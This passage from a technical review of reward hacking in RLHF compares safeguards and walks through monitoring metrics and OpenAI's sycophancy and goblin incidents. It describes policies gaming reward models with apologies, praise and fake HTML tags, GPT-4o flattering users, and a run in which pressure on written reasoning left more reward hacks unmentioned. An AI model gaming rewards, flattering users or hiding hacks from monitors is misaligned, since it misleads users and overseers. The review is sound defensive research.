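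Refitting the reward model can also help without any reweighting, because the new model may make different accidental errors, and the policy can't keep exploiting the old ones. An unweighted refit would be a useful control. The clearest support for the weights themselves comes from an experiment that used them without flattening, on a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward model. Ordinary training stalled as the reward model's accuracy fell, while the reweighted version came close to the best possible reward.

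Reweighting also can't show how judges would rate a behavior that the policy has learned but that appears in none of the old pairs.

### Retraining on the policy's own answers

Collecting fresh comparisons avoids that limit. In the straight-line example, refitting the reward model on answers around $x = 2$ gives it a downward slope, which moves the policy back. But the new slope is accurate only near $x = 2$. If each round of training moves the policy by 2, it will alternate between 0 and 2 and never settle at the best value, 1. Shorter rounds would solve this particular problem.

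In iterative training, the policy's answers also determine the data for the next reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, ask what gradient a policy would follow if it took this into account. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the usual objective, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model's weights after retraining on answers from the policy with weights $\theta$. The chain rule gives

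$$\frac{d}{d\theta} J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{usual policy gradient}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

Here the derivative passes through the reward model's weights and how they change with new data, not through its input answer. PPO and GRPO omit this term because they treat the reward model as fixed.

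The steering term has the same form as a policy gradient, so it acts as a correction to each answer's score. The correction estimates how training the reward model on that answer would change the scores of the policy's answers in general. It can be calculated exactly in one simple case, where the reward model is a weighted sum of features, including a constant, and developers fit it to true quality by ordinary least squares. Least squares makes the average score on the training answers equal their average quality, so the correction is true quality minus the score. Adding the correction to the score gives true quality, so a policy that maximises its score after retraining also maximises quality.

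In this case, leaving out the steering term can do harm only if the policy can change its answers in a way the reward model can't represent. The usual gradient may then point the wrong way, even immediately after a refit. If the reward model can represent every way the policy can change its answers, its remaining errors cancel out of the gradient and the steering term is zero.

Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. In the loop they describe, the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining the reward model on the policy's answers reinforces its errors. Retraining does not always do this, because honest labels on exploitative answers should normally expose the errors. The paper's simulations fit the narrower claim that collapse is most likely when the reward model is too small to represent true quality. In a ten-dimensional toy problem with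 a small neural reward model, ordinary iterative training first approached the best action and then drifted away, while training with a steering correction reached it. A larger reward model substantially improved ordinary training.

The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large network, so the team replaced it with a simpler one. For a reward model fitted to known qualities $U$, the simplified correction is

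$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y) - U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

The correction lowers the scores of overrated answers and raises those of underrated ones, most strongly where retraining would change the score most. Since $U$ is normally unknown, a second version uses the change in score between the last two reward-model checkpoints. If the score fell, the reward model had probably overrated the answer.

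They then tested the pairwise forms of both corrections on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight answers, the program selected one using the reward model's score, with or without a correction, and the policy trained on it. Another copy of Llama-3.2-1B labelled the comparisons. A separate 9-billion-parameter model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA.

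| Correction, compared with none | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Using reward-model checkpoints | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The 63.2% is not a fair measure of foresight because that version consulted the labeller while choosing among answers, which gave it information about quality that ordinary training lacked. The version based on checkpoints needs no extra labels, but its lead is small, at 52.5% with ties counted as half a win. The significance tests treat questions as the repeated unit, so they don't measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

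The setup was also unusually prone to collapse because the team froze the reward model's main network and retrained only its final classification head. Teams that already retrain their reward model could try two simpler changes before adding a steering correction: updating the whole network and keeping comparisons from earlier rounds.

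## Limiting exploitation during training

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a run in which the reward model had learned from its comparisons to give apologetic answers high scores. The policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until the run collapsed. Huang and colleagues give no figures for this case, but it is useful for judging safeguards because the fault is ordinary. An apology is fluent text that the reference model sometimes writes, and its score doesn't have to be extreme for training to reinforce it.

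The safeguards below act on different parts of training. A KL penalty or a pessimistic ensemble changes the score, sign robustness changes the advantage, gradient regularisation changes the gradient, and early stopping limits the number of updates.

### The KL penalty

With the KL penalty in the reward, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as under the reference model loses about $3\beta$ from its score, whether it is an improvement or an exploit. Suppose the reference model writes an excellent answer once in a thousand tries and a useless apology equally often, and the reward model scores both 2 points above everything else. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimal policy writes each of them 4.9% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises this to 43% each, and no value of $\beta$ makes the excellent answer more likely than the apology.

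Developers choose $\beta$ by training several policies with different values and keeping the policy that a trusted judge prefers. The right value varies widely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, settled on 0.01 for Pythia 1B and 0.1 for Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same summarisation task.

These values are so small that the penalty hardly limits where training would eventually end up. If an answer scores 1 point above another, the ideal policy multiplies its relative odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, at $\beta = 0.1$, and by $e^{100}$ at $\beta = 0.01$. Much of the restraint comes instead from the length of the run, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping. When Ono and colleagues lowered $\beta$ to 0.001, quality collapsed even with their own safeguard.

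The penalty requires one extra pass through the reference model for each answer, plus the memory to hold that model. Tuning $\beta$ takes far more compute because each value requires a separate training run.

### Early stopping

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training, scoring them with a measure not used in the reward, and keeping the best one. It doesn't change how the parameters are updated, and it needs only one training run. Ono and colleagues' results show how much lost quality it can recover. They trained Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts and measured how often a gold reward model preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

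| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.0% | 55.8% |
| The same, with sign robustness | 60.0% | 62.1% |

Sign robustness leads by 39 points at the end of training but by only 6 at the best checkpoints. Comparing a safeguard with an unprotected run only at the final step will therefore mostly measure the benefit of stopping training on time.

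The best-checkpoint figures are somewhat inflated. A win rate measured on 512 test prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so picking the highest of many checkpoints favours those that scored well by chance. A team should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its result on another, preferably with a different judge.

Early stopping also can't separate good changes from bad ones. If the policy starts apologising before it has learned to summarise well, no checkpoint will summarise well without apologising.

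### Gradient regularisation: the argument

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, even if that is far from the reference model. Ideally, the objective would include the reward model's error on the policy's current answers, but measuring that error requires new labels, so they use the size of the policy gradient as a substitute.

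The first of the three steps in their argument is that penalising large gradients steers training toward flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's weights hardly affect the expected score. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any smooth peak, so the penalty favours flat peaks only because training never sits exactly at the top. Suppose two peaks have curvatures of 1 and 10, and the policy's weight is 0.1 away from the top of each. The slopes are 0.1 and 1, so the squared gradient is 100 times larger on the sharp peak.

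Second, if the score hardly changes when the weights change, similar outputs rarely have very different scores.

Third, if similar answers have similar true quality, any such pair is an error. Suppose the true qualities of two similar answers differ by at most 0.5, but their scores differ by more than 3. The reward model predicts a preference of more than 95% for one of them, while the correct figure is at most 62%. The paper proves that the reward model's loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least

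$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P,$$

where $K$ is the gap in scores, $L\delta$ is the largest possible gap in true quality, and $P$ is the probability that the policy writes such a pair. In this example, the excess is at least $0.22P$.

The proof assumes a policy with continuous outputs and normally distributed noise, so it doesn't cover text. It also doesn't address flat errors. If a reward model adds a point to every apologetic answer, rewording an apology doesn't change its score, so apologies form a flat region with the wrong value. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such regions. A small gradient is also ambiguous because a policy that has collapsed onto one bad answer has a gradient near zero.

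### Gradient regularisation: the computation

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the usual policy loss and $g$ its gradient. The method minimises $\mathcal{L} + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|g\|^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty's gradient is $\gamma H g$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is far too large to compute, but its product with $g$ is just the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $g$. Two ordinary gradients are enough to estimate it:

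$$Hg \approx \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta + \varepsilon g) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The program samples and scores a batch of answers and computes the gradient $g$. It shifts the weights by $\varepsilon g$, computes a second gradient $g'$ on the same answers with the same scores, and restores the weights. It then updates the policy with $g + \gamma(g' - g)/\varepsilon$. The reward model still supplies only scores, and neither gradient passes through it.

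In the maths experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001. The formula then reduces to $g'$, so apart from gradient clipping, the policy followed the gradient measured at slightly worse weights. For preference tuning, $\gamma$ was usually larger. Ackermann and colleagues shifted only the transformer blocks, not the embedding or output layers.

The second gradient adds little time when generation takes most of the training time. In one maths setup, generating a batch took 7.4 seconds, while the update took 0.06 seconds without regularisation and 0.15 seconds with it.

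### Gradient regularisation: the results

Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models. They report win rates against reference answers to general instructions for preference tuning, and accuracy on GSM8K for maths. The maths reward came either from rules that checked the answer and its format, or partly from a small AI judge.

| Training reward | Policy | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
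|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Maths, rules | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Maths, rules | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Maths, AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Maths, AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The clearest evidence comes from the runs with an AI judge, because the policy's answers can also be checked against known correct ones. Without a penalty, a 0.5B policy learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's score rose while accuracy fell, and the gradient grew as the exploitation began.

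The advantage over a KL penalty is less certain in maths, because the team reused $\beta$ from the preference experiments without tuning it, though they didn't tune $\gamma$ for maths either. They also put the standard KL estimate from the TRL training library in the loss, so the penalty probably used the swapped KL divergence. A well-tuned penalty with k1 in the reward might have done better.

For the learned reward model, the team did tune $\beta$ and stopped every run early, so these gains come on top of early stopping. But GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the comparisons and judged the results. When the team repeated the whole 1.5B experiment with three seeds, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 2.2 points on average. The 6-point lead at 3B comes from a single seed, with only two values of $\beta$ tried.

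On summaries, Ackermann and colleagues report stronger results for reference resets, which periodically make the current policy the new reference model. In theory, $k$ rounds with coefficient $\beta$ lead to the same ideal policy as one round with $\beta/k$. In practice, resets gave a higher gold score at a similar proxy score. Gradually lowering $\beta$ also helped, but less. Resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1% but made no difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The researchers think resets work as implicit gradient regularisation, because the gradient and the reward model's error both shrink late in each round.

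Explicit regularisation may not do as well on that task. In their ablations with Pythia 1B, it reached at most 58.4%, below even the tuned KL penalty's 62.2%. Each result came from a single run, and the settings may not match those of the main experiment, so a direct comparison on summaries would be useful.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models. In 2023, Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the scores: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two are pessimistic because they give an answer a score below the mean when the models disagree.

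Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects all three:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\Big).$$

It gives the mean score when $\beta$ is large and approaches the lowest score when $\beta$ is small. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues recommend this last version as the default, with $\beta$ set to the run's KL coefficient.

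That default can fail badly. If eight of ten reward models score an apology 3 and the other two score it −1, the mean is 2.2 and the sample variance is 2.84.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −12.0 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the recommended version gives a score far below the lowest from any model. Many runs use KL coefficients of 0.1 or less, so a team should tune the variance penalty separately. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test the rule in training.

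Pessimism only helps if the models disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what averaging leaves behind. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance by 40%, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. The bound on how much best-of-$n$ overrates the answer it selects depends on the square root of this variance, so five models lower the bound by only about 23%.

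The ensemble's scores alone also can't reveal an error that all its models share. If every model scores apologies one point too high, the scores are the same as if apologies were really one point better. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure looks like an error shared by all the models. Afrin and Shihab therefore suggest using two outside measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge.

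Early studies found that ensembles of reward models reduced exploitation. Eisenstein and colleagues also reported in 2023 that ensembles kept their members' shared flaws, and that members with different pretraining helped more than members that differed only in fine-tuning. Ono and colleagues' newer results are discouraging. They averaged the scores of three reward models with different seeds and subtracted a penalty proportional to the scores' standard deviation. On summaries, this ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four comparisons, including 6.1% against 21.0% for Pythia 1B. Larger members didn't help. On general instructions, the ensemble did better than a single reward model, at 38.3% against 26.9% and 46.9% against 42.3%. But the SFT models already scored 37.8% and 47.9%, so the ensemble mainly prevented training from making the policy worse.

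A pessimistic score can also come from a single reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from the reward model's internal representations. The penalty grows as an answer's representation moves in directions where the SFT model's answers hardly vary and the reward model had little to learn from.

### Advantage sign robustness

Ono and colleagues ask how much the reward model would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage, and with it the direction of the update. The score is a weighted sum of the reward model's last-layer features $h$, so the smallest change to those weights that flips the sign for answer $j$ has length

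$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over the group. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 2, but the first is at distance 1 from the group's average features and the second at distance 8. Their values of $\Delta$ are 2 and 0.25. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the first advantage shrinks to 1.5, while the second becomes −2. The method therefore reverses the least reliable updates. The program sets $\epsilon$ for each batch so that a chosen share of the answers, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, has $\Delta$ below $\epsilon$. The method adds almost no time because scoring the answers with the reward model already produces all the required numbers.

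| Policy and task | SFT model | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

The gain for Pythia 1B also appeared when Gemma-3-27B, which had no part in the training or the labels, judged the summaries. It preferred the policy's summaries to the reference 43.7% of the time with SignCert-PO and 13.3% without it. The benefit is smaller where ordinary training already works, and a 6.9B policy improved only from 87.3% to 89.0%. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a rival method that keeps the policy close to the kind of answers in the reward model's data reached 78.3%.

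The baseline for Pythia 1B may also be weak. The search over $\beta$ included 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing in between, while Ackermann and colleagues searched from 0.03 to 0.08 on the same task and reached 62.2% with a KL penalty alone. Ackermann and colleagues also had more than twice as many comparisons, which may explain part of the difference. When Ono and colleagues used five times as many comparisons, their own Dr. GRPO result rose from 21.0% to 63.3%. They also selected every method's settings on the evaluation prompts.

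A simpler version that ignores the features and uses only the size of the advantage achieves most of the gain, with a win rate of 54.3%. It subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage in a batch, which reverses the sign of any advantage smaller than that amount. It takes a few lines of code and is a sensible baseline for any more elaborate method.

### Reward models that read the policy's hidden states

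To address the apology problem, Huang and colleagues propose R2M, a reward model that also receives the policy's hidden states, the activations from its last layer. These states are meant to show how the policy is changing. They sorted answers by hand into exploitative and normal ones, and found that hidden states were more similar within each type (average similarities of 0.67 and 0.75) than between the two (0.45).

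R2M adds an attention layer to the reward model that combines the policy's hidden states with the reward model's own representation of the answer. After every policy update, R2M retrains only that layer and the scoring layer. It needs no new labels because it uses the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt as a preference pair.

This is also its main weakness, because if the reward model already overrates apologies, an apology will often win the pair and retraining will reinforce the error. A second loss term is supposed to widen the gaps between scores, but it first divides the scores by their standard deviation, so widening every gap by the same factor doesn't change it. Instead, it rewards giving one answer a score far from the others.

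Using the policy's internal states to compute the score also makes the score depend on the policy's weights during training, which adds a second term to the gradient. R2M leaves this term out. That seems wise, because the term would push the policy toward internal states that score well.

R2M raised LLaMA3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5% with RLOO and from 29.5% to 35.6% with GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B gained about 3 points with each algorithm. On summaries, Pythia-2.8B rose from 75.3% to 81.6% with RLOO. Retraining only the scoring layer, without the policy's states, gave LLaMA3-8B a win rate of 31.0% with RLOO, and replacing the states with noise gave 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information.

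The judges, which included GPT-4, were separate from the reward model. But Huang and colleagues don't describe a search over the baselines' KL coefficient, and R2M's policies drifted further from the reference model, so part of the gain could come from stronger optimisation. Huang and colleagues also didn't run R2M on the case that collapsed into apologies.

### Matching the safeguard to the cause

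The two oldest safeguards, searching $\beta$ in steps of two or three and scoring frequent checkpoints with a separate judge, should come first. Without them, a team can't tell whether a newer method adds anything. After that, more preference comparisons may help more than any change to the update. Shrinking the advantages is the easiest addition to try, and gradient regularisation is reasonable when generation takes most of the training time. An ensemble is worth the extra compute mainly when its members come from different pretrained models.

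| Cause of exploitation | Safeguards that act on it | Safeguards likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model overrates a common style, such as apologising | New comparisons that include the style; a KL penalty or early stopping to limit its spread | Ensembles trained on the same comparisons; gradient regularisation, if rewording doesn't change the score; R2M, if it learns from its own rankings |
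| One reward model has accidental errors | An ensemble with varied pretraining | A KL penalty, which slows good changes equally |
| The policy has left the answers the reward model learned from | A KL penalty; early stopping; fresh comparisons; off-policy correction | Averaging models that learned from the same answers |
| Small score differences are mostly noise | Sign robustness; centring without dividing by the standard deviation | A KL penalty |
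| Slight changes in an answer cause large changes in its score | Gradient regularisation | Early stopping, if the policy finds such answers at once |
| Very rare answers have enormous scores | A penalty on the Rényi divergence | A KL penalty |

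## Watching a run and tracing a behaviour to its reward

The reward model's score rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits an error in the reward model, so a team can't tell from the score alone what is going wrong or which safeguard to choose. The team therefore needs to take several other measurements at every checkpoint, using a fixed set of prompts that the policy doesn't train on.

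| Measure | How to compute it | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Mean score on the fixed prompts | Using the training batch, whose mix of prompts changes |
| Independent quality | Win rate against the starting policy, from a judge or checker with no part in the reward | Choosing a judge that learned from the same comparisons |
| KL divergence | Mean log-ratio to the reference model over whole answers | Dropping the measurement along with the penalty |
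| Reward variance | Variance among answers to one prompt, averaged over prompts | Using the spread over the whole batch |
| Answer length | Mean number of tokens, and the share of answers that hit the limit | Ignoring cut-off answers, which hide further growth |
| Entropy | Mean uncertainty per token | Summing over the answer, so that longer answers raise the figure |
| Marked habits | Share of answers with each listed word, phrase or format, by prompt category | Listing only habits that someone has already complained about |

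Standard software does part of this monitoring. According to the *GRPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's TRL library, TRL logs the KL divergence only if the penalty's coefficient is nonzero, and the default is zero. It computes the standard deviation of rewards over the full batch, so the figure includes the differences between prompts that the baseline removes. TRL also logs the share of samples whose group has identical rewards, but a learned reward model's scores almost never tie, so that share can stay near zero while the spread within groups becomes tiny. For diffusion models, verl-omni's *Training Metrics* recommends watching the average standard deviation of rewards within groups, because it usually declines before many groups reach zero.

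The same metric name can also refer to different quantities. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes PPO's entropy metric as a sum over each answer's tokens and GRPO's as an average per token.

The metrics TRL lists for GRPO don't include an independent measure of quality or a count of the model's habits. But TRL logs each reward function's score separately before computing the weighted sum, so a team can track a word counter or a second judge by adding it as a reward function with a weight of zero.

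### An invented log, line by line

Suppose a team trains a general assistant with a learned reward model and tests the assistant on the same 500 prompts every 100 steps. The team has flagged one habit, opening an answer by praising the question.

| Step | Score | Win rate | KL (nats per answer) | Reward variance | Length | Entropy | Opens with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 50% | 0.0 | 0.68 | 210 | 0.62 | 4% |
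| 100 | 0.45 | 57% | 1.5 | 0.66 | 215 | 0.60 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.80 | 62% | 3.6 | 0.63 | 225 | 0.58 | 9% |
| 300 | 1.10 | 62% | 7.0 | 0.70 | 250 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 400 | 1.55 | 56% | 13 | 0.59 | 290 | 0.47 | 70% |
| 500 | 1.85 | 47% | 22 | 0.12 | 300 | 0.30 | 97% |

Step 0 is the baseline. By step 100, the score and the win rate have both risen and little else has changed, which is what real improvement looks like. The trend continues at step 200, where praise has about doubled from the baseline but, at 9%, is still easy to dismiss.

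By step 300 the score has risen another 0.30, but the win rate hasn't moved and praise has more than tripled. The increase in praise doesn't stand out in the KL column, because raising one behaviour from 4% to 30% adds only about 0.4 nats and the policy has already moved 7.

The team can now test its suspicion by deleting the opening sentence from a few hundred answers and scoring them again. Suppose the average score of answers that open with praise falls by 1 point, and falls by the same amount when the team replaces the praise with a neutral sentence instead. Praise then adds about 1 point to an answer's score, so its spread from 9% to 70% of answers accounts for 0.61 of the 0.75 points that the average score gains between steps 200 and 400.

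This also explains why reward variance rises at step 300, which could be mistaken for a good sign. A feature worth 1 point adds $p(1-p)$ to the variance if a share $p$ of the answers to each prompt have it and it is uncorrelated with the rest of the score. Praise adds 0.08 at step 200 and 0.21 at step 300. Without it, the variance would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.49. The reward model gives a stronger training signal at step 300 only because the policy has partly learned the bad habit of praising.

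At step 400 the win rate has dropped by 6 points. Each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so this drop might not be convincing on its own, but the figures in the praise column make a real decline very likely. At step 500 the score is at its highest, yet the judge picks the untrained policy's answers slightly more often than the trained policy's. Reward variance has fallen from 0.59 to 0.12. The near-universal praise explains only about 0.18 of that fall, so the answers to each prompt must have become more alike in other ways too, which fits the drop in entropy.

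The team should go back to step 200, which has the same win rate as step 300 with less drift and less praise. Continuing from step 500 with a repaired reward model would be slow because 97% of answers there contain praise. At that rate, every answer would contain praise in about 78% of groups of eight, and those groups would provide no direct training signal against it.

Other combinations point to other causes. If length rises with the score, the team can compare longer and shorter answers to the same prompts to see whether the reward model scores longer answers higher. If it doesn't, the next thing to check is how the loss averages over tokens. A rising KL with a flat score usually means that the updates are following noise. Falling entropy and reward variance show that the policy is settling on one kind of answer, and someone has to read the answers to tell whether that kind is good. A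 habit that grows in only one category of prompt suggests a reward that applies only there.

### How flattery got through in GPT-4o

A team can collect many of these measurements and still miss the problem, as OpenAI did in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company knew the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

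The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Each change had looked beneficial individually, but such changes can favour flattery when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a plain one, and each of three changes moves the difference by 0.12 in favour of flattery. The flattering answer still scores 0.18 lower with any one change, but 0.06 higher with all three. By the covariance condition, light optimisation then makes flattery more common instead of less.

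| Check before release | Result | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | They did not cover behaviour broadly or deeply enough, and none that OpenAI used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Did not block the release | They focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The metrics lacked detail on flattery |
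| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users |

The A/B test was the weakest of these as a check on the new reward. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was testing the model partly on the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will score better on such a test however many people take part.

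OpenAI observed the flattery, the good test results and the testers' doubts, but it inferred the cause and calls its explanation an early assessment. Its account doesn't include the weights of the reward signals or the result of a run without the thumbs data, so readers can't tell from it how much the thumbs signal contributed. The role of memory is even less certain, because OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made the flattery worse but had no evidence of a broad effect.

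The company has since added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

A year later, OpenAI had better evidence about an odder habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. After users complained in November 2025 that the model was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked it to include the word "goblin". OpenAI found that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was very alarmed until the habit became more obvious in GPT-5.4.

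The first clue came from splitting ChatGPT's traffic by personality setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of the traffic. This alone doesn't show that a reward was responsible, because instructions to be playful could produce some mentions of goblins without any special training.

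To test the rewards, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

That percentage is a share of datasets, not of outputs, and it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would favour creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely to occur by chance.

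Comparing outputs for the same task was the right design, because only score differences within a prompt affect the update. But outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness rather than the word. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the text again would separate the two effects, as deleting the praise did in the invented log. OpenAI doesn't report such a test. The distinction hardly matters for the policy, because training makes a word that often appears in high-scoring answers more common whether or not the word caused the high scores.

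The habit then spread beyond the prompts that earned the reward. OpenAI tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, from which OpenAI infers that the behaviour transferred from the Nerdy training. We would expect similar proportional increases from shared weights. If training raises the logit for a rare word by 1.1 everywhere, the word becomes about three times as likely everywhere, rising from 0.3% to 0.9% in one setting and from 0.01% to 0.03% in another. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison run that left out the Nerdy reward, because some other change during training could also have raised both rates.

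Developers often use one model's outputs as supervised training data for later models, so a rewarded habit can spread to those models and outlast the reward. OpenAI searched the supervised data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI's explanation is a feedback loop in which rewarded text entered the training data and led to more goblins, but its account doesn't report how much of the increase came from that loop.

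OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop suggests that the mentions came mainly from use of that personality, but it doesn't show that the model's underlying tendency to produce them had gone. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to its Codex prompt to suppress mentions of goblins.

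In both cases, people noticed something odd in the text before any metric showed a problem. A model's written reasoning can provide similar clues, but only if training hasn't taught the model to leave them out. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning. Over that run, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

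### Rewarded habits and reward-seeking

Rewarding text about goblins can make a model more likely to write about them without the model representing that they were rewarded. Researchers disagree about whether the same process also produces models that predict what will be rewarded and choose their outputs accordingly.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that models trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE usually don't become reward optimisers. A reward optimiser here is a model that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner's argument is that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and the policy need not represent the reward at all. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations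 at those moments are mostly about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no particular reason to press the button, because training never reinforced thoughts about it.

Turner argues that training selects equally for high reward and for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner therefore rejects the common argument that training should produce policies that want reward because it selects for policies with high reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but most human desires are for other things. Turner allows that models may acquire some weaker interest in reward, and leaves language models' pretraining for later analysis.

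The strongest objections concern cases where the reward does not match the task. In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, one of the developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued that a policy that understands the world well will get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the first approach over time. He added that limited exploration would protect against this only if the reward matched the task perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden applied the point to human feedback, where a model can almost always get slightly more reward by reasoning about which answer the rater will score highest.

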